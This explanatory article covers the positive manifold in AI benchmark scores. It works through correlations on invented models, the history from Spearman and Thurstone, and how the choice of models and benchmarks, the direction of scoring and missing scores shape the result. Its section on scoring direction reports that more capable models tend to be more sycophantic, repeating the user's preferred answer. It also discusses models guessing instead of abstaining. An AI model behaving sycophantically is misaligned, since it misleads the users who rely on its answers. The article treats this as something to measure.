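# The positive manifold in AI benchmark scores: what it is and when it can be interpreted

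## What a positive manifold is, in people and in AI models

A positive manifold is a pattern in which scores on every test in a set correlate positively with scores on every other, so whoever does well on one test tends to do well on the rest. Psychologists have found it in people for more than a century, and the idea of a measurable general intelligence grew out of it. Since 2023, several studies have reported the same pattern in large language models. One of them, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), found it in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests.

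In AI testing, the test takers are AI systems, called models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as school arithmetic problems or short programming exercises, that yields one score per model. A battery is a set of benchmarks analysed together, and its scores fill a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.

### Correlation, worked through on five invented models

The models and benchmarks in this table are invented, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

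| Model | Arithmetic | Reading | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 15 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 25 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 20 |

The correlation between two benchmarks, written r, measures how closely their scores rise and fall together across models, on a scale from −1 to 1. When one score is plotted against the other, the points lie exactly on a rising line if r is 1 and exactly on a falling line if r is −1. If r is 0, the points show no linear trend.

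To work out r for arithmetic and reading, we subtract each benchmark's average from its scores and call the results x for arithmetic and y for reading. We then calculate xy, x² and y² for each model and add up each column.

| Model | x | y | xy | x² | y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | −10 | 300 | 900 | 100 |
| B | −10 | −20 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
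| E | 30 | 20 | 600 | 900 | 400 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The products xy do the real work. A product is positive when a model lies on the same side of both averages, and negative when it lies above one and below the other. Dividing their sum by a measure of how widely the scores spread keeps the answer between −1 and 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum xy}{\sqrt{\sum x^2 \times \sum y^2}} = \frac{1200}{\sqrt{2000 \times 1000}} \approx 0.85$$

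This is Pearson's r, the standard correlation coefficient. The same steps give 0.57 for arithmetic and coding, and 0.70 for reading and coding. All three correlations are above zero, so the battery shows a positive manifold, even though individual models don't all follow the pattern. B scores higher than A in arithmetic but lower on the other two benchmarks, and C is exactly average in arithmetic and reading but has the highest coding score of the five.

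### The definition and the number of pairs

A battery of K benchmarks has K(K−1)/2 pairs, because each benchmark pairs with K−1 others and multiplying K by K−1 counts every pair twice. Three benchmarks give 3 pairs and eight give 28. In *Factorial Studies of Intelligence*, the psychologists Thurstone and Thurstone (1941) had 63 variables for each of 710 Chicago schoolchildren, so they had to compute 1,953 correlations.

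*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) formally defines a positive manifold in AI models as a Pearson's r above zero for every pair of benchmarks, calculated from pairwise-complete observations with at least five models for each pair. "Pairwise-complete" means that each correlation uses all the models that have scores on both benchmarks. Most real score tables have gaps, so the correlation between benchmarks 1 and 2 can rest on a different group of models from the correlation between 1 and 3. The invented table meets the definition, with no gaps and the minimum of five models.

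This definition sets no minimum size for the correlations. A correlation of 0.01 satisfies it as well as one of 0.99, but a single correlation of −0.01 anywhere in the table breaks it. A large battery is therefore less likely to meet the definition than a small one, because it has more correlations that could fail it.

Psychologists usually apply the term less strictly. The website Clearer Thinking gave people 62 cognitive tests, which makes 1,891 pairs. Of the correlations, 1,847 were positive and 44 were negative, and the negative ones averaged only 0.07 in size, against 0.42 for the positive ones. Clearer Thinking reasonably took this as good evidence for a positive manifold, although its battery does not have one by the strict definition. So "all positive" in a study of eight benchmarks and "positive manifold" in a study of human abilities may not be quite the same finding. Psychologists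 use the term for a strong general tendency toward positive correlations, with a few exceptions near zero.

### Spearman's finding and the general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman published the original finding in 1904, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. His 123 subjects were children at a village school in Berkshire, boys at an expensive preparatory school, and some adults. He measured the smallest difference they could detect between two tones, weights or shades. He then compared the children's results with their examination places and their teachers' impressions of them. For the village children, he also used their reputation for common sense, which he established by asking the oldest child about the others.

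Spearman's best-known table comes from the preparatory school and covers four school subjects, the ability to tell tones apart, and musical talent. He applied the formula above to the boys' ranks instead of their raw marks.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
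| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive, and they average about 0.61. Some of the evidence is thin, because the correlations between pitch and the school subjects come from only the 22 boys who were taking music lessons. With the other boys included, these correlations drop to between 0.39 and 0.60. Spearman also knew that individuals could depart from the pattern, and mentioned that the best musician in the school was far from the top in his studies.

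Spearman was most struck by the order of the correlations, which almost always shrink down each column and along each row. One would expect this pattern if all six measures depended on a single common factor to different degrees. The measure that depended on it most would correlate best with the others, and the next most dependent would come second. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because they all draw on one "fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He called it general intelligence, which psychologists have since shortened to g. He did not say in the paper what the function might consist of.

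Researchers now summarise such tables in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The first principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, after all benchmarks are put on a common scale, with weights chosen to capture the largest possible share of the variance (the differences between test takers). In the invented table that share is about 81%. A general factor is an unobserved variable in a statistical model that is assumed to explain what the scores have in common. In the model, every benchmark score depends partly on this factor and partly on something specific to that benchmark. In both cases, a benchmark's loading is how strongly it depends on the component or factor.

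The typical values for people are well established. In the literature that Ilić and Gignac summarise, the average correlation between cognitive tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor explains 40 to 50% of the variance. The figures are similar outside the rich countries where most of the testing has taken place. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) collected 97 samples with 52,340 people in total and found that the first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average. The standard deviation across samples was 12.9 percentage points, so a sample at 35% or 57% would not be unusual. Human values vary widely, depending on which tests people took and who took them.

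### Where the term comes from

The phrase "positive manifold" came later than the finding and seems to have had a different meaning at first. It probably comes from the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who developed methods for finding several factors in a table of correlations where Spearman had looked for one. In *The Vectors of Mind*, a lecture to fellow psychologists, Thurstone (1934) pictured each test as an arrow. The correlation between two error-free tests is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so tests whose arrows nearly coincide have a correlation near 1, and tests whose arrows are at right angles have a correlation of 0. His later book of the same title (Thurstone, 1935) has a chapter on "the positive manifold".

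That chapter comes between one on isolating factors and one on transforming them, which suggests that the phrase referred to loadings. Thurstone's later paper, *A new rotational method in factor analysis*, makes this clearer by offering a technique for cases where one can assume a positive manifold. Rotation turns the axes that represent the factors, like redrawing the grid on a map, so it changes the loadings but not the correlations. An assumption that helps with rotation is therefore about loadings. Here, it is that the axes can be placed so that no loading is negative. Clearer Thinking also notes that the term once meant something else. These sources don't rule out uses of the phrase before 1935.

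Both meanings are still in use, but they are not equivalent. *A note on the positive manifold hypothesis* (Borg, 2018) showed that with more than two factors, all-positive correlations are necessary for all-positive loadings but far from sufficient. In terms of the arrows, positive correlations mean that every pair is less than 90 degrees apart, while positive loadings mean that all the arrows fit together between axes at right angles. With two factors, the arrows lie on a flat sheet, and any set that meets the first condition also meets the second. With three factors, the axes form the corner of a room, and the widest round cone that fits into that corner has an opening of about 70 degrees. Arrows spaced all the way round a cone of 80 degrees are all positively correlated, but no rotation of the axes will fit them all into the corner.

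The AI studies use "positive manifold" to mean positive correlations among benchmark scores. These correlations do not determine how many factors there are or whether the factors' loadings can all be positive at once.

### Differences between models, not levels of skill

A correlation depends only on how far scores deviate from their average. If every coding score in the invented table were ten points lower, B would score 0% and the best model 20%, but all three correlations would stay the same. A positive manifold describes how models differ from one another, not how good any of them is. A single model therefore cannot have a positive manifold. If five models all scored 100% on every test, the correlations would be undefined, because every deviation would be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero.

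Ilić and Gignac point out that computer scientists and the public commonly use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a level of ability, usually the human level. In psychology, general intelligence is a pattern of differences that appears among weak test takers as well as strong ones. Gignac and a colleague had therefore proposed that AGI should refer to the positive manifold in AI systems rather than to a level they reach. Under that definition, a group of weak models could exhibit AGI, which is consistent but would mislead people who see the term in a headline. Ilić and Gignac preferred "artificial general ability", partly because they were unsure whether language models show intelligence or only learned achievement.

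Models can also have general intelligence in the everyday sense without showing a positive manifold. This would happen if several models each surpassed human experts at every task, but the ones slightly better at mathematics were slightly worse at writing.

### Three separate claims

People often conflate three claims about the positive manifold, each of which needs its own evidence: that the correlations are all positive, that one factor summarises them, and that one mechanism causes them.

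One can check whether the correlations are all positive by computing them from the score table and looking at their signs. The result is less reliable if the table has missing scores or covers few models.

Positive correlations alone do not show that one factor summarises the scores well. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.9 with each other, two writing benchmarks do the same, and each mathematics benchmark correlates at 0.1 with each writing benchmark. All six correlations are positive, and the first principal component captures a little over half of the variance. But a second component, which contrasts mathematics with writing, captures almost all the rest, so a one-factor summary would miss the table's most obvious feature, the split between the two subjects. The statistician Cosma Shalizi observes in *Factor Models in Statistics* that a general factor must exist mathematically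 once the correlations are all positive and one has decided to use a factor model. Reporting that an all-positive table contains a general factor therefore adds little, and it is more informative to report how much of the variance the factor explains and whether it suffices alone.

Thurstone had already made a similar complaint in 1934. He accepted that positive correlations made it legitimate to postulate a common factor of intelligence, but he thought one factor was rarely enough for a battery of tests. Where one was enough, he thought, it was often because researchers had chosen the tests carefully or thrown out those that did not fit. Someone could assemble several such batteries, each with its own single factor, mix a few tests from each, and find that the mixture needed more than one factor. It would then be unclear which of the original factors was the general one. The same worry applies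 to Warne and Burningham's 97 samples. A writer in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, remarked that finding one factor in dataset after dataset does not make it the same factor each time, although the writer thought a shared factor was the obvious explanation.

The claim about a mechanism goes further than the other two. A shared mechanism would be a capacity inside a model that it uses on many different tasks and that causes its success on them. A table of correlations does not show such a capacity. Thurstone compared choosing factors to describing a moving particle, whose acceleration a physicist can attribute to one force or to three forces along different axes, whichever is convenient. He also said that Spearman's later idea of g as a kind of mental energy was not crucial to the case for a common factor. Krakauer makes the same distinction, using "psychometric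 g" for the statistical regularity and "psychological g" for a single capacity that would explain it. *A Gaggle of Gs* (Tredoux, 2025) recounts that Godfrey Thomson, Spearman's long-standing opponent, doubted that g was more than a mathematical artefact.

Models can share a mechanism without showing a positive manifold. If every model in a study had an all-purpose capacity to the same degree, that capacity would not contribute to the differences between models, and so would not contribute to the correlations between benchmark scores.

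People have long mistaken the average of several test scores for the cause of those scores. Thurstone and Thurstone saw no harm in an intelligence quotient as long as its users understood it as the average of several tests. They thought it was wrong to suppose that the average measured "some basic functional unity".

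## Choosing the models and the benchmarks

A correlation between benchmark scores depends on which models and benchmarks are used. Across all five invented models, arithmetic and coding correlate at 0.57. Without A and B, the two weakest coders, that correlation falls to −0.33, and the correlation between reading and coding falls from 0.70 to −0.50. The positive manifold disappears even though the remaining models' scores are unchanged. Anyone who reports a positive manifold therefore has to explain how they chose the models and benchmarks, and readers have to ask whether other sensible choices could have changed the sign of a correlation.

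Ilić and Gignac's study is a useful example of these choices, because they explained most of them and published their data. Their 12 tests form 66 pairs, and every correlation was positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73. The study is now dated, since its models are from the first half of 2024 or earlier. Half of those with a known size had fewer than about 7.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, the models averaged 18%.

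### Which models count as distinct

The scores covered 3,862 uploads to Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can upload a model. Many uploads are near-duplicates, made by training an existing model a little further and uploading it under a new name. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) lists 25 models picked at random from the platform's leaderboard. Four have "llama" in their names, after a family of models that Meta released.

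Near-duplicate models can raise or lower a correlation. In the invented table, adding three copies of B would raise the correlation between arithmetic and coding from 0.57 to 0.60, while adding three copies of C would lower it to 0.43. Adding three copies of every model would leave the correlation at 0.57 but raise n from 5 to 20, so the result would look much better supported than it is.

Ilić had kept all 1,232 models on the leaderboard. For the 2024 study, Ilić and Gignac tried three ways of excluding models that were not distinct enough, which left 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models. Their main results come from the strictest sample, which excluded 85% of the uploads. The results were similar in all three samples, which is good evidence that near-duplicates did not create the pattern.

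Deleting rows can't make the 591 models fully independent of one another. Ilić and Gignac argued that models can share an architecture and even training data and still differ in ways that affect performance, such as how long they were trained. That is true, but what two such models share may still account for most of their strengths and weaknesses. Resampling whole developers at a time is a better check than deleting rows.

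The same problem now arises from model settings. Developers offer one model at several effort levels, which control how much work it puts into a problem, and leaderboards often list the levels separately. *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a September 2026 page from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, covers one such level, and the company's list then had 643 "models". On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company's benchmark of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places at three effort levels, with scores of 67, 65 and 64. Entering these as three rows counts one model three times. It is safer to pick one level per model, by a rule fixed before looking at the correlations.

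### Which benchmarks enter the battery

Ilić and Gignac planned their battery around the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the dominant classification of human cognitive abilities. They chose three tests for each of four abilities.

| Ability | Tests |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Elementary mathematics problems; GSM8K; HellaSwag (picking a sensible continuation of a text) |
| Knowledge | Law and ethics; health; miscellaneous |
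| Reading | European history passages; US history passages; WinoGrande (working out which noun fits a sentence) |
| Mathematical knowledge | Algebra, statistics and econometrics; elementary mathematics; elementary and high-school mathematics |

Nine of the 12 come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 15,908 questions on 57 subjects. The other three are GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

Some of these tests are nearly interchangeable. The three knowledge tests correlate with one another at 0.98 to 0.99, and the two history tests at 0.97. Such pairs raise the average but give little evidence of how far ability carries over from one kind of task to another. If we keep only the health test from the knowledge group and only European history from the history pair, 36 correlations remain, and their mean drops from 0.73 to about 0.67. All 36 are still positive, so the redundant tests mainly made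 the pattern look stronger.

A more serious limitation is that the whole battery is text. Human intelligence tests usually include spatial puzzles, and often tests of short-term memory and speed, but the Hugging Face data had none of these. Ilić and Gignac acknowledged that this probably inflated the general factor, and it was one reason they avoided the word "intelligence". But they replied that the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard set of human intelligence tests, are about as uniform as their battery, yet correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

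Measurement error may explain much of that remaining gap, as they also suggested. A test's reliability is the share of its score variance that is not random error, and random error weakens correlations. If two tests are equally reliable, their observed correlation is the error-free correlation multiplied by their reliability. The model tests had a median reliability of 0.97, whereas Ilić and Gignac thought that the reliability of human subtests is probably 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. If the model tests' reliability were 0.78, the models' average correlation would fall from 0.73 to about 0.59, which is within the range for human verbal tests. At 0.88, the average reliability in the Wechsler manual, it would be about 0.66. The positive manifold may therefore be not much stronger in models than in people tested on similar material.

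The scores did not group into the four planned abilities. Ilić and Gignac first fitted a statistical model with four narrower factors and a general factor above them, but abandoned it because two of the narrower factors had a negative leftover variance, which is impossible. They then tried statistical models with one factor and with two. Both fitted poorly, reaching 0.81 and 0.87 on an index where they wanted at least 0.95.

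The statistical model that Ilić and Gignac accepted has a general factor behind all 12 tests, a second factor behind the knowledge and reading tests, and three extra links between pairs of tests that correlated more closely than the factors could explain. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance. This figure deserves more caution than the 66 positive correlations, which don't depend on the statistical model, because Ilić and Gignac chose that model after seeing others fail on the same scores.

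Ilić had reported a much higher figure in 2023. One factor explained 85% of the variance, and the average correlation was 0.84. The models, the battery and the statistical model all changed between the two studies, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the drop. The battery probably mattered, because 57 of the 60 subtests Ilić started with were MMLU subjects. Ilić also split random selections of these subtests into two halves and extracted a general factor from each, and the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. Both halves came almost entirely from the same exam, so this correlation is weaker evidence for one general ability than it seems.

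Correlations between scores can be weaker in a more varied battery. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The models that did better on the puzzles were not necessarily the ones people preferred. This does not contradict a positive manifold, because a correlation can stay positive when a few models are out of order, as the invented table showed. But it does suggest that a battery of school and university exams will show stronger correlations than one that also includes puzzles and human preferences.

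No complete list of tasks exists from which to draw a fair sample. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that an ability such as mathematical reasoning can appear in endlessly many situations, so no set of questions can be proved to cover it. Researchers can at best state which kinds of task their battery covers and limit their claims to those.

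### Which items stay in

Before testing for a positive manifold, Ilić and Gignac checked whether each item (a single question in a benchmark) correlated positively with the total score on its own test. For some tests, they dropped items that did not. This choice, which they mention only in a footnote, favours positive correlations.

If the models that do best on a test tend to get one of its items wrong, the answer key may be mistaken or the wording misleading. Federiakin describes such items as harmful to estimating ability and counts the chance to exclude them as an advantage of psychometric methods. Excluding them is also standard practice in human testing. Gignac and Ilić later used standard item selection in *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* to build short AI benchmarks with statistical properties comparable to those of well-designed intelligence tests.

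The same rule that removes bad items also removes valid ones that contradict the general pattern. If stronger models fell for a certain kind of trick question more often than weaker models do, that would be a real exception, and the rule would delete it. However, the rule compares each item only with its own test, so it does not directly select for agreement between tests. It seems unlikely to have produced a table whose lowest correlation is 0.35. Rerunning the analysis with every item included would show whether it did.

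Item overlap can also create correlations, because a model that happens to get a shared question right gains on both tests. Three of the 12 tests in the 2024 battery took items from MMLU's elementary mathematics section, but they correlate with one another at only 0.35, 0.56 and 0.65, and 0.35 is the lowest value in the whole table. Overlap may have raised the 0.65 a little, since the final statistical model needed one of its extra links for that pair. The highest correlations are among the knowledge and reading tests.

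In 2023, Ilić had selected subtests differently, keeping only those on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more. This reduced the 60 subtests to 22. Most items had four possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. The rule is reasonable because scores near the guessing level are mostly noise. But noisy subtests correlate weakly with everything, and sometimes negatively, so dropping them makes it more likely that the remaining correlations are all positive. It also limits the result to what most of those models could already do to some extent.

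### Abilities that all models have, or all lack

The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they demand, argued in 2026 that results of this kind can be interpreted only if the population of test takers is stable and the tests are diverse. Human testing meets the first condition fairly easily, because the structure of people's abilities changes little over time. Psychologists took decades to meet the second. In AI, new models replace old ones within months, and nobody has established what range of tasks would be diverse enough.

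The changing population matters because correlations depend only on differences between models, so an ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, does not affect them. As models improve, an ability can begin to affect the correlations when some models gain it and stop once all of them have it.

Models rarely get exactly equal scores on a real benchmark, and nearly equal scores are worse than ties because one model's small error can decide the sign of a correlation. Suppose the five invented models take a spelling test and four of them score 100%. If A, the weakest at arithmetic, scores 99%, spelling and arithmetic correlate at 0.75. If E, the strongest, scores 99% instead, they correlate at −0.75. Including a benchmark that nearly every model has mastered can therefore produce meaningless negative correlations. Removing such benchmarks makes an all-positive result easier to get,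 but it is usually right as long as the rule for removing them does not depend on the correlations.

Testing companies often make such changes. The October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, and most scores fell as a result. Between September and November 2026, Artificial Analysis also replaced five of the nine benchmarks in its overall index and revised the other four. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the new battery consists mostly of long practical tasks in office work, programming and science, and shares no tests with the 2024 battery. It is still mainly text-based and in English. A positive manifold in these scores would be a new finding about different models and tasks, not simply a replication of the old one.

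The ADeLe Team attribute the conflicting results so far to the two unmet conditions. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models, while Ilić found one. In 2025, Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found two components in a set of benchmarks that mostly tested reasoning and mathematics. Differences in models and benchmarks could well explain the different counts, although the methods varied too.

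The ADeLe Team go further and call it inconsistent to believe that models have only one to three underlying abilities when their performance is so uneven across tasks. This objection is weaker because, as their own argument implies, the number of factors depends on how models differ from one another. If all models were excellent at translation and hopeless at planning, each would be very uneven, but that unevenness would add nothing to the correlations. A single factor is therefore compatible with any number of abilities. The team also propose an alternative, a list of 18 abilities defined in advance, so they have some interest in the failure of methods that infer abilities from correlations, but their two conditions are still sound.

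### Which direction counts as better

A correlation's sign also depends on whether higher scores mean better or worse performance. If we score the invented coding benchmark by the percentage of tasks failed, every deviation from the average changes sign. Coding's correlation with arithmetic then goes from 0.57 to −0.57, and its correlation with reading from 0.70 to −0.70. In a battery of K benchmarks, reversing the scoring of one changes the sign of its K−1 correlations with the others.

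Reversing benchmarks cannot always produce a positive manifold. Any three benchmarks have three correlations among them, and reversing one benchmark changes the sign of exactly two. An odd number of negative correlations therefore stays odd, so if a trio has one or three, no choice of directions will make all its correlations positive. If it has two, reversing the benchmark they share will. In the group of C, D and E, for example, both negative correlations involve coding, so counting coding failures as successes would produce a positive manifold. Nobody would accept that for coding, where the right direction is obvious, but the right direction is often unclear for benchmarks of behaviour.

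The best examples come from *Safetywashing*, in which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of AI safety measure something other than general capability. They gave each model a capability score, the first principal component of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which captured 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. They then rescored the safety benchmarks where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated their rank correlations with the capability score.

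| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | More correct answers in graduate-level science | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Less difference in how it treats social groups | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Fewer stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Less bias when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
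| Sycophancy | Less repeating of the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on the benchmarks at the top rose with capability, so those benchmarks could be added to an ordinary battery without disturbing a positive manifold. Scores on the middle ones were only weakly related to capability, since Ren and colleagues classed any correlation below 0.40 as weak. Scores on the bottom two clearly fell as capability rose.

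WMDP, a multiple-choice knowledge test, shows how much the direction of scoring matters. Ren and colleagues reversed its scores because, for safety purposes, knowing less is better, and the reversed scores correlate with capability at −0.88. If the same answers are scored by how many are correct, the correlation is 0.88. Counting correct answers is the natural choice for a study of ability, so the −0.88 is not a real exception to the positive manifold.

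Sycophancy is harder to classify. If we counted agreement with the user as success, it would correlate with capability at 0.67, but it would be odd to call this an ability. A researcher could reasonably leave out a sycophancy benchmark because it measures a tendency and not a skill. It would not be reasonable to leave it out or reverse its scores just because the correlation was negative, since the positive manifold would then result from the researcher's choices about what to include and how to score it.

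Two formulas applied to the same answers can give quite different correlations, even when both point in the same direction. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chances of being right. Calibration error compares the two directly, and after rescoring it correlated with accuracy on MMLU at only 0.20. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the correct answers, correlated with accuracy at 0.96. The Brier score's correlation is higher because it adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. If a battery included both MMLU accuracy and Brier scores on MMLU, the correlation between them would partly be accuracy correlating with itself.

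Guessing raises the same problem in current models. AA-Omniscience has a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rest are questions it declined to answer or answered only partly, so a low rate means that the model usually avoids guessing when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis reverses this rate in its overall index so that higher is better, and counts it separately from accuracy.

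In late 2026, models that knew more did not always guess less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in factual accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, yet at maximum effort Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 answered 12% of all questions wrongly, which is roughly 57% of the 21% it did not get right. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, came third at 8%.

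These few models are not enough for a meaningful correlation, and the leaders can change quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, Anthropic's model came first mainly because it guessed little, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked where they did because of their accuracy. But if a battery measures both accuracy and how little a model guesses, the two could easily correlate negatively. For most users, holding back is better than guessing wrong, so Artificial Analysis's choice to score less guessing as better is sensible. A researcher who does the same should report the correlation whether it is positive or negative.

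## Correlating benchmarks when most of the score table is empty

Researchers who have chosen their models and benchmarks usually find that most of the scores they need do not exist. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the table. After merging near-duplicates and keeping only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, they had 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Their August 2026 update has a larger table, but only 15.0% of its cells are filled. Anyone computing correlations from a table like this has to decide how to treat the empty cells, and that decision can change the correlations.

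### Why scores are missing, and how the gaps bias r

Many gaps come from timing. Developers stop running a benchmark once nearly every model does well on it, so recent models have no score on it. Older models came out before the newest benchmarks existed, and few people go back to test them, partly because a full set of evaluations can take days and cost thousands of dollars. Other gaps arise because most public scores come from developers' own announcements and reports, and developers choose which results to include.

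Benchmark scores are not missing completely at random. Van Ginkel, a methodologist at Leiden University, explains that data are "missing completely at random" when the chance of a gap depends on neither the values we have nor the values we lack, as when someone skips a question by accident. Such gaps do little harm because the remaining data are still a fair sample. In benchmark tables, a gap due to timing depends on the model's release date, which we know, but one due to a developer's choice may depend on the missing score itself, which is much harder to correct for.

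The bias can go in either direction. Suppose the developer of C, the best coder among the five invented models, publishes its coding score but not its middling arithmetic score. Arithmetic and coding then correlate at 0.80 among the other four models, compared with 0.57 among all five. The correlation rises because C fitted the pattern worst. Suppose instead that C's scores are all public, but A and B came out before the coding benchmark and were never tested on it. Only C, D and E then have both scores, and the correlation among them is −0.33, as we saw earlier.

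Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried to estimate the direction of the bias from the score table itself. He applied a method that economists use for selectively reported data to Papers with Code, a public collection of results from machine-learning papers. The method estimates, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether the unrecorded influences that lead authors to report a score also tend to raise it. The estimate was 0.87 for one pair of image-recognition datasets and −0.90 for machine translation. In 8 of 13 attempts it reached an end of the scale, which means the method failed. The method works reliably only with a variable that affects whether authors report a score but not the score itself, such as a page limit, and Howe had no such variable. He presents the results as a warning, not as estimates.

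### Complete cases and pairwise-complete observations

Suppose again that only C's arithmetic score is missing. The table below shows the three correlations under several ways of handling the missing score. The last two rows use a value predicted from one of C's other scores, with a straight line fitted to the other four models.

| Treatment | Arithmetic and reading | Arithmetic and coding | Reading and coding |
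|---|---|---|---|
| No scores missing | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Complete cases | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Pairwise-complete | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Filled in from reading | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Filled in from coding | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

A complete-case analysis drops model C, which raises the correlation between reading and coding from 0.70 to 0.99 even though neither benchmark is missing any scores. The advantage is that every correlation is computed from the same models. If scores are missing completely at random, the method is also unbiased, as van Ginkel notes, and its only drawback is a smaller sample.

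Keeping only models and benchmarks with no gaps discards little data when few scores are missing. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, dropped 181 of the 4,576 models on a leaderboard after finding that the gaps were unrelated to model size, publication date or overall performance. Much more is lost in a table that is three-quarters empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the largest groups of models with no gaps and found 42 models for four benchmarks, 11 for seven, and only 6 for thirteen. The 78 correlations among those thirteen benchmarks would all be calculated from the same six models. The benchmarks that remain are also likely to be the most popular, which may not be the most varied.

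Pairwise-complete observations keep more of the data, and Krakauer's definition of a positive manifold relies on them, but two benchmarks may still have few models in common. If the gaps in the 84-model table were random, two benchmarks with average coverage (23.3%) would share about 4.6 models (84 × 0.233²). Popular benchmarks share more, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that the overlap is often only 5 to 12 models, so sampling error is large.

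In *Ad-hoc solutions*, part of a textbook on missing data, van Buuren says the pairwise method works best when the data are close to normally distributed, the correlations are low and the gaps are completely random. He does not recommend it otherwise. In benchmark tables, the correlations are high and the gaps are not completely random. High correlations are a problem because they tightly limit one another's possible values, and correlations calculated from different groups of models can break those limits.

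### Correlations that contradict one another

Suppose a pairwise-complete table gives a correlation of 0.9 between benchmarks 1 and 2, 0.9 between 1 and 3, and 0.1 between 2 and 3. Each correlation may be correct for the models used to calculate it, but no single set of models could produce all three.

In Thurstone's picture, the correlation between two benchmarks is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so a correlation of 0.9 puts the arrows about 26 degrees apart. Arrows 2 and 3 are each that far from arrow 1, so they can be at most 52 degrees apart, and their correlation must be at least 0.62. It can't be 0.1, because that would require an angle of 84 degrees.

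For the general limits, we split the scores on benchmark 2 into a part that benchmark 1 predicts and a remainder unrelated to benchmark 1. We then do the same for benchmark 3. The predicted parts contribute r₁₂ × r₁₃ to the correlation between 2 and 3. The remainders can add to that or subtract from it, depending on how they correlate with each other:

$$r_{12}r_{13} - \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{13}^2)} \;\le\; r_{23} \;\le\; r_{12}r_{13} + \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{13}^2)}$$

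If two of the correlations are 0.9, the third must be between 0.62 and 1 (0.81 ± 0.19). *when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves the formula and shows that the limits cannot be tighter, because some sets of scores reach them.

The determinant of the correlation table gives the same test in one number:

$$D = 1 + 2r_{12}r_{13}r_{23} - r_{12}^2 - r_{13}^2 - r_{23}^2$$

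If all three correlations come from the same models, D cannot be negative. Here it is 1 + 0.162 − 0.81 − 0.81 − 0.01, or about −0.47.

Contradictions can be much harder to spot. *When is a correlation matrix not a correlation matrix?* (2012), from the software company SAS, gives the example of an analyst who forecasts correlations of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 among three currencies. These would look like a positive manifold, but when two of the correlations are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62. With 0.6, D is −0.008. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the groups of models are comparable. *Analysis of a five-factor capital market model* (2022) calculates that even three correlations drawn at random between −1 and 1 are compatible about three times out of five.

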